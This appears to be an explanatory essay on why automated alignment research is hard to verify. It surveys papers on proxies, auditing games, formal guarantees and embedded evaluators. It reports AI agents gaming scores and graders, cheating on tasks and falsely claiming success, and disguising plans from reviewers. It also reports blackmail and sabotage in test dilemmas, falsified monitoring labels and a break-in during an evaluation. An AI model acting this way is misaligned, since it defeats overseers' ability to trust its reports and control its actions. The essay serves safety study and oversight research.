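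In the LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes three of its projects. Each used four to six Claude agents, which typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results. In one project, the agents had to teach a model made-up combinations of concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team later paused copies of the agents mid-task and asked what they were trying to do. Several described chasing the score in ways the researcher had not noticed.

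In the most successful project, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, that would survive later training. Their first attempts already got top marks, so the score could no longer measure improvement. The agents devised harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods, and they did the same when the team repeated the run. In the third project, a language model graded an essay. After about 150 submissions, the essay had hardly changed because the agents had concentrated on the grader.

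The Arcadia team also had trouble understanding the results, because the agents described their work in increasingly private language over each run. One title from late in the backdoor project included "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". Arcadia's agents could submit results under such titles, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents started a fresh session for every method and had to explain it in a mini-paper.

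## Why errors in automated alignment research may go unnoticed

The Arcadia team at least knew that it no longer understood its agents' reports. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute described a more dangerous case in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They worry that research could read well, survive careful review and still be wrong. Such research could lead a company to release a dangerous model, even if none of the AI agents that did the research had tried to deceive anyone.

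### Four premises

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a series of models, each of which helps people study the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it is not strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys that model, partly to help assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first model is not scheming. They also leave out the possibility that the research simply fails, because people would then know they had no solution.

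Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. People cannot directly measure whether a very capable model is aligned, because they would have to put it where it could do serious harm and see what it did. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. Somebody has to decide what the proxies imply about the real model, and human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed.
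3. The mistakes that AI agents make in this work are likely to be harder to spot than those of human researchers.
4. A company may act on a wrong assessment before anyone corrects it, and the result could be catastrophic.

If all four are true, the assessment has to be right the first time, and people could be confident in one that is badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues argue only that this could happen.

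Like alignment researchers, the physicists who designed gravitational-wave detectors in simulation relied on tests that left things out, but they knew from physics what was missing. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory for their own tests.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The second premise uses a distinction from Jan Leike, who worked on the original weak-to-strong experiment at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic. In 2024 Leike described research tasks as ranging from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on the right answer to a crisp task, which has clear criteria for success, but may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy task, which lacks them.

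A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. It is hard to write down what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognise one immediately. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise:

| Task | Clear criteria? | Can people judge the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem | Yes | Yes |
| Say whether a picture contains a bus | No | Yes |
| Say what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one | No | Not reliably |

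Hiring more reviewers doesn't correct systematic mistakes. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out, but if the reviewers share a bias, adding more of them only makes everyone surer of the same wrong answer.

Bowkis and colleagues take an example from physics. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physics recovered because people kept testing its ideas. This kind of correction has worked less well in psychology, where it is harder to verify a hypothesis with confidence.

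Tasks that look well defined can also involve fuzzy decisions. An agent that tests a model for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the transcript. Each choice is small, but together they determine what the result means.

### Feedback that is both safe and direct

Charlie Griffin, also at the institute, explained the fourth premise a month earlier in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not predict what happens in the body.

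Research that makes models more capable gets fairly safe and direct feedback. It may be hard to tell whether an idea is good, but researchers eventually see whether it improves the model's benchmark scores, and a failure mostly costs money. The equivalent experiment in alignment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe the results. Griffin thinks automated alignment research can keep up with capabilities research only if people find alignment tasks with better feedback, and leaves open whether such tasks exist.

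The long delay before Heawood found the gap in Kempe's four-colour proof did no harm. Alignment researchers can also learn from mistakes after the fact while a model is too weak to do much damage, because a company can find the misbehaviour and retrain the model. With later models, the first serious failure might leave no chance to retrain.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

Human researchers also make mistakes that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI agents' mistakes may be worse. The first is optimisation for approval. Developers train models partly on human judgements of their work, which removes only the mistakes that people notice.

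Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10 percent. The reviewers find 50 mistakes and miss 50. Now suppose training removes 90 percent of the obvious mistakes and 10 percent of the subtle ones, leaving 5 obvious and 45 subtle. The reviewers find 9 and miss 41. The number they find has fallen by 82 percent, so the agent seems to have improved a lot, but the number they miss has fallen by only 18 percent.

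Models sometimes pass off bad work as good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent. In the study by Chen and colleagues, eight of the 39 methods excluded for cheating involved an attempt to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewer. People or monitors caught all of these cases, so they are evidence that models will try to mislead a reviewer, but they don't show how often models succeed.

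Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. A reviewer could check every line of the code and find nothing wrong. Less obvious clues could also reveal the test to the model, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text.

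AI agents are also likely to produce more similar outputs than different people do. Human research groups have different backgrounds and can catch each other's mistakes, but copies of one model share the same training and may miss the same errors. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models that proposed the methods, reviewed the code and ran the audits all came from Anthropic.

The volume of automated research also makes errors harder to find. That study produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, and reviewers who have to read quickly will catch fewer mistakes. An assessment that draws on thousands of studies may also depend on connections between them that nobody has noticed.

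The last reason is that solutions for superhuman models may rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Mathematicians can use Lean to check such arguments, but nobody has written fixed rules for checking an argument that a model is safe. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, because people have so far understood even the strangest alignment techniques that agents have produced.

Mistakes would spread further if agents also designed the measures they optimise. Human researchers devised the score used in the weak-to-strong study, called performance gap recovered. If an agent devised such a score and it had a hidden flaw, every technique that other agents chose using that score could inherit the flaw.

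### Five tests that miss the same fault

An assessment can also be wrong when every study behind it is sound. Suppose a company has five tests for a dangerous fault, and each test misses the fault 20 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five tests miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or 0.032 percent. But if the tests share a flaw, such as a format that the model recognises as a test, they may all miss the fault together, up to 20 percent of the time.

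The difference has a large effect on the final estimate. Suppose people thought beforehand that there was a 10 percent chance of the fault, the tests never raise a false alarm, and the model passes all five:

| How the misses are related | Chance that all five miss the fault | Chance that the model has the fault after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.032% | 1 in 28,000 |
| Half come from a shared flaw | 10% | 1 in 91 |
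| All come from a shared flaw | 20% | 1 in 46 |

In the middle row, a shared flaw makes all five tests miss together 10 percent of the time, and the remaining misses are independent. The result is already much closer to the last row than to the first. In the last row, the company would have learned as much from one test as from five.

Each test has the same miss rate in all three rows, so studying the tests one at a time cannot show which row is right. People would have to run all five tests on the same known faults and see which faults they miss together. Comparing the tests in pairs may not be enough. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of fault, and test A misses kinds 1 and 2, test B misses 1 and 3, and test C misses 1 and 4. Each test misses half the faults, and any two both miss a quarter, as they would if they were independent. But all three miss the same quarter of the faults,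 kind 1, when three independent tests would all miss only an eighth.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. If the papers all assume the same wrong theory of how AI systems behave, they may fail together. A shared weakness can also appear suddenly. For example, several papers might safely assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, until a new model learns to do it.

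Even checks with unrelated flaws can fail together, as Lean's kernel and nanoda did on the false Collatz disproof.

An assessor who suspects a shared flaw can still make a reasonable estimate by counting the five tests as little more than one, though much of the testing will have been wasted. The danger is greatest when the assessor has no reason to suspect one.

### Two models with nearly the same score

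There is some direct evidence on whether a good score carries over to new situations. One technique from the weak-to-strong study did well in the original experiments but made no clear difference to a production model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed case. It tested several ways of stopping Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI system learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

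Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests on average. The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on examples in which the AI system avoided the bad option, but this helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when they told the model that wrote the examples to think about honesty, rules and human oversight, then removed this instruction before training. The answers in these examples also explained why the bad option was wrong.

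The researchers also tried something quite different. They trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These are the results, with the amount of training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test | About 30 million | 15% |
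| The same kind, with better reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but in a separate automated audit, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

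The advice data also depended on Claude rewriting each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, which might look like routine editing, the model misbehaved in 19 percent of the tests instead of about 1 percent. An agent that skipped it could easily have concluded that the whole idea was bad.

Something similar happened with released models. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) cited the near-zero rate of such misbehaviour since Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of how effective simple fixes can be. In May, Kutasov and colleagues, including Leike, reported that Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison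 does not isolate the effect of that training. Sonnet 4.5 had also done much better than its predecessors in a broader audit that Leike cited, so there was real progress, though less than the near-zero score suggested.

AI models have continued to misbehave in new situations. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, coached whistleblowers and falsified labels used for monitoring AI systems. These studies show that such behaviour is possible but do not measure how common it is.

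These findings support the premise that proxies can mislead. They are weaker support for the claim that nobody will notice, because in the main experiment a separate audit revealed the difference by using situations unlike those in the training data. However, Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations the audit does not cover.

### When a benchmark decides

Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and largely accept their argument about fuzzy tasks, but dispute how much alignment research the second premise covers. They argue that reducing a well-measured failure is not a fuzzy task and is comparatively safe to automate. People choose the benchmarks before the search starts, and the scores determine whether a method works, so a persuasive but mistaken write-up cannot turn a failed method into a success.

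This is a good answer for the step in which agents compare methods. But people still have to choose the benchmarks beforehand and decide afterwards what a high score means, and both tasks are fuzzy. Chen and colleagues' best fix for deception looked much better on benchmarks than in the audit, and they could not determine from any score which result was closer to how the model would behave in use.

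They also list problems their approach does not address. Some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Their agents also did not try very hard to avoid detection. An agent optimizing harder for its score might tamper with the scoring or report only its luckiest runs.

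### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

A broader reply had appeared a year before the paper. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number go up" work, they ask whether a measured quantity has improved.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether an explanation fits the data and what it predicts.
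- In conceptual research, they have no experiment or formal proof to rely on when they need an answer, so they can only think and argue.

Carlsmith classes much alignment research as normal science. For example, researchers found that training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in other ways too. People can disagree about why, but each explanation makes testable predictions. Alignment researchers also have advantages over biologists and neuroscientists, because they can look inside a model, change it and repeat experiments at computer speed. People have a good record of judging normal science, so Carlsmith disputes the second premise for this part of the field.

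He is much less confident about conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the future, where people go on disagreeing for a long time. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate. He also accepts that a mistake in the assessment might leave no chance to try again. His view of safety assessments is therefore similar to that of Bowkis and colleagues.

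Carlsmith also points out that people can judge a piece of work by how it was produced as well as by reading it. They trust a physics textbook partly because of who wrote and reviewed it. To judge an AI system in this way, researchers could train it on easy physics problems and see whether it also does well on harder ones they can still check. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to check. Carlsmith notes that this method fails if the system is deliberately misleading them, but Bowkis and colleagues assume it is not.

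They object that researchers can't directly measure how well an ability carries over to a task whose answers they can't evaluate. Physicists can test a method at each level of difficulty where they can check the answers, but the important step in alignment is from models that could not do catastrophic harm to models that could, and nobody can safely check that step beforehand. Carlsmith responds that researchers should automate the experimental work first and use it to improve how people evaluate everything else. He is also aiming first for AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, so people don't need to judge superhuman work straight away.

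### Leike's case for optimism

In 2023 Leike told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. People could confirm the Jacobian counterexample overnight because checking it was easier than finding it. Bowkis and colleagues dispute that this difference helps with fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's approval of such work does not show that it is correct.

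By January 2026 Leike agreed that such tasks were a serious difficulty. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress and did not really know why. But he thinks researchers can automate a good deal without solving this problem, because they already have ways to measure progress in several areas. These include the weak-to-strong score and automated auditing, though he calls the auditing very imperfect. For other areas, he suggests writing a detailed marking scheme and refining it until it is hard for agents to exploit.

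Leike also replies that people will be able to follow the arguments, at least at first. The immediate goal is an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, and people in the field should be able to understand its work. He expects them to lose this ability as models become more capable, and calls that the hard problem. His reply therefore depends on the first automated researchers being trustworthy enough to help with that problem, but Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden mistakes to start accumulating at this first stage.

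If agents turn out to have poor judgement about which experiments are worth doing, Leike suggests letting them try many things, filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones many times. A reader of the post objects that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and copies of one model may not. The reader adds that people cannot check each judgement call separately, even small ones such as which results to plot, because an agent makes dozens of them in any long piece of work. Replication by the same model would probably still catch a result that was due to chance, but if the model has misunderstood what the experiment measures, it may make the same mistake every time.

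## Attempts to apply the older checks to alignment

Copies of one model may repeat the same misunderstanding each time they replicate a result, so alignment researchers have looked for checks that depend less on the model's own judgement. They have borrowed four from older sciences: tests with hidden answers, formal proofs, explanations that people can follow, and inspection by outsiders. Each check worked in its original field because a particular condition held there, but none of these conditions yet holds fully in alignment research.

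### Hidden objectives for auditors to find

CASP's organisers can score a predicted protein structure because the protein has a shape that experimenters can measure without telling the predictors. Nobody can measure a language model's objective that way, so researchers choose the objective themselves. In what they call an auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams try to find out what it is.

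Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe one that they ran at Anthropic in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They built the model in three steps:

1. They trained it on made-up documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate in them.
2. They trained the model to exploit most of these flaws.
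3. They trained it not to admit this when users asked.

The finished model also exploited flaws that the second step had left out. It had learned a general strategy of doing whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, not just a list of habits.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could look inside the model and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. This is weak evidence because only one team lacked that access, but it is consistent with the argument outside evaluators now make for deeper access. Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave AI agents the same task. A single agent succeeded in 13 percent of its attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent.

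These are real success rates, because the planted objective is known, but they all concern that one objective, whereas CASP has scored about 1,300 targets. Even a perfect record on a handful of planted faults would prove little, because an auditor who misses 26 percent of faults still has a 5 percent chance of finding ten out of ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a miss rate of 10 percent with the same confidence would take 29 successes in a row.

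That calculation also assumes that the faults auditors face later will resemble the planted ones, and they may not. The training data in the Anthropic game included documents that described the flaws, so a team that searched the data could read what the model had learned. An objective that arose by accident would come with no such documents, and it might be a mixture of weak tendencies that appear only in some situations, which would be harder to recognise than a single deliberate aim. On the other hand, the third training step made the planted objective harder to find than a fault that a model does not conceal.

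Auditors have begun to look for natural faults as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plans to search OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from its scores. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anything METR finds will be a real fault, but if it finds nothing, nobody will know whether the model was sound or the auditors missed something.

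### Proofs that an AI system is safe

Lean could certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood because the statement was exact and experts had vetted it beforehand. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose something similar for AI systems. Their scheme has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
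- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

The best certificate would be a proof that the specification holds for every input. If that isn't possible, the certificate could give an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computing time.

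Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. Someone could also plant a fault that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges, since about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

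They concede that testing can support a simple numerical claim. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The "probably" is needed because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of getting through a million without failing. It takes about three million miles without a failure to bring that chance down to 5 percent. The conclusion also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

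The main objection to the scheme is that nobody knows how to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. They give the example of a rule that the system must never do anything that may plausibly cause a person to be harmed, and say that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. Counting every injury as harm would forbid surgery, while weighing injuries against benefits would require someone to quantify both. A system that did nothing would trivially satisfy many such rules, just as the map that leaves every point in place trivially satisfies the requirement of a constant determinant.

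One proposal is to use several specifications at once, or a range of them with probabilities attached, possibly obtained by training. This spreads the risk of a bad definition. But if a specification comes from training, people still have to ask whether the training captured what they meant, which the proof was supposed to settle. The world model raises a similar difficulty, because it has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, including the effects of a capable system talking to millions of people.

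The objection is weaker for narrow tasks, where people can sometimes say exactly what would count as harm. It's also weaker for the ordinary software around a model, because a rule that no message may leave a certain machine is much easier to state than a rule that the model must be honest.

Proofs have become much easier to produce since 2024, as Alpöge's 17-million-line proof shows. According to a post listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, language models are making it feasible to formally verify software at a much larger scale. This helps only where people can already write the specification.

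### Short proofs about very small networks

Even with an exact specification, someone has to prove how well a network meets it, and nobody chose the numbers that make up the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied tiny networks that pick the largest number from a short list and tried to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy.

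The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. If a list has four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. A computer can check them all, but each number added to the list multiplies the total by 64, so this soon becomes impractical. Understanding how the network works can reduce the number of checks. Suppose, to simplify, that it gives most weight to the largest number on the list and then copies that number to the output. A proof could then check the weighting for each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers and the copying for each of the 64 numbers.

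*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out the general form of the method. A program takes the network and a proposed explanation of how it works, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The explanation works like a certificate, because if it is wrong, the guarantee is still true but too low to be useful.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs and that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees. They also ran into an obstacle they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation is never exact, and a proof has to assume that all the small errors go in the same direction. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.7 points, and ten approximations may each be off by 0.1. In the worst case the errors add up to 1 and overturn the answer, so the proof fails. If each error were equally likely to go in either direction, they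 would overturn it only about 1 percent of the time. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, but that would give up the guarantee that made a proof attractive.

The researchers used networks that had one layer and lacked some standard components of language models. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from the proofs. Two more papers on the method had appeared by 2025, but it is still very far from working on a production model.

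### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Mathematicians can make the Riemann proof readable slowly because Lean has already confirmed the result. If an explanation contradicts what Lean certified, the explanation is wrong. Alignment researchers also want people to be able to follow an AI system's work, but they usually have no separate confirmation to check an explanation against, so a clear and convincing explanation may be mistaken.

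Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. They had noticed that training a model only to get school mathematics right could make its written solutions harder to follow. Their method is a game that repeats in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
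2. A larger model, the helpful prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. Another, the sneaky prover, learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.
4. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the next round begins.

The training includes a sneaky prover because a verifier trained only on honest mistakes would be easy to fool. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to mislead. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though nobody had trained the models on human reactions.

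The same people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. So the method made honest work easier to check but also produced a model that was better at deceiving people. That is tolerable when readers know which prover wrote a solution, but with a future model, they would be trying to find out whether the solution was honest.

The training also needs an answer key to determine which solutions are correct. School mathematics has one, but nobody has a key to questions such as what a test on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. Kirchner and colleagues think the method could help people supervise superhuman models. For that to work, models trained to write clearly on problems with known answers would also have to write clearly on problems without them.

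### Chess concepts and grandmasters

People can also try to learn the ideas a machine uses, instead of making it write for them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for unfamiliar ideas inside AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another network and that seemed to be missing from human play.

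Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again with new ones. All four improved. The players got no explanation in words, so they had to work out each concept from examples.

Four people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the study is good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge. It is weaker evidence that the ideas are right. The players scored well by choosing AlphaZero's move, which is worth choosing because AlphaZero wins. An AI system that proposes alignment techniques has no comparable record, because nobody has yet seen how its techniques work on models powerful enough to do great harm. Researchers who learned to think like such a system might therefore only be learning its mistakes.

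### The retreat from explaining whole networks

A full explanation of a model would help with nearly all of this. Auditors could read off its objective, and a method like that of Gross and colleagues could turn the explanation into a proof. For years, finding such explanations was the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had largely shifted to research likely to help with safety within 18 months.

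Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translations, though the team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly.

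Part of the reason is urgency. So far, people have caught a good deal of misbehaviour by reading the reasoning models write before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people will need to look inside them before a complete theory is likely to exist.

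A partial explanation can still be useful, as it was for Thompson's evolved circuit. After models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, Anthropic's team investigated what the models had been "thinking" at the time. An explanation of one incident supports a conclusion about that incident, but it can't show that the model has no other faults.

### METR inside Anthropic

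Outsiders could check the Riemann proof and challenge the A-Lab because they had the original material, but they still don't have most of AlphaChip's circuits. AI companies' unreleased models and training records are at least as closed. The companies say they can't simply publish them because some of the material would help competitors or criminals, and have begun giving inspectors access instead.

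Outside evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the company is using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, says tests of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the break-in.

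On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

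METR published two reports within three weeks that show both sides of this arrangement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. It adds that these models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a finding that a company in control of the report might well have cut.

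The other, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to list what was missing, and it warned that much of the hidden evidence could be read in more than one way. Readers therefore know how confident the inspectors are but can't examine the reasons, much like those who heard that the Kepler referees were 99 percent certain.

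The independence of evaluators is another difficulty. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it. It has also brought in the consulting firm Accenture, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Outsiders may find it hard to see Accenture as independent given the size of the partnership. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to pay for such work, what inspectors should see or how they should report their findings.

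### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations, each with a limited task:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
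| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and possibly the company's monitors | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, unpaid, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can read the unedited reasoning of a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may publish nothing about internal-only models. OpenAI can also ask for redactions in the rest of what they publish. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce will report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused.

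Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research cannot publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as essential. The explanation helps readers judge how much weight to put on a reassuring report, though they still can't know what the missing evidence would have shown.

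Critics think the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said employees are useful because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than inspection.

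Wider access would not remove every difficulty. In September the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned against talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when there was so little to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. An accountant can inspect a company's books because accountants agree on what the books should contain. METR's people at Anthropic disagreed with the company about whether its models had crossed a warning line, despite having unusually good access.

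The same gaps recur across the four practices:

| Practice | Condition that made it work in science | Does alignment research meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blind tests | Many answers that exist independently of the testers | Only partly: researchers know the answers for faults they planted, and have few of those |
| Formal proof | An exact statement that people agreed on before the proof | For toy networks and some ordinary software, but not for "behaves as its developers intend" |
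| Making results understandable | A separate way to confirm the result while people learn to follow it | For school mathematics and, through an engine's wins, for chess, but rarely for judgements about safety |
| Outside inspection | Access to the original material, freedom to publish it and agreed ways to measure it | Access is growing, but companies can withhold evidence and the measures are unsettled |
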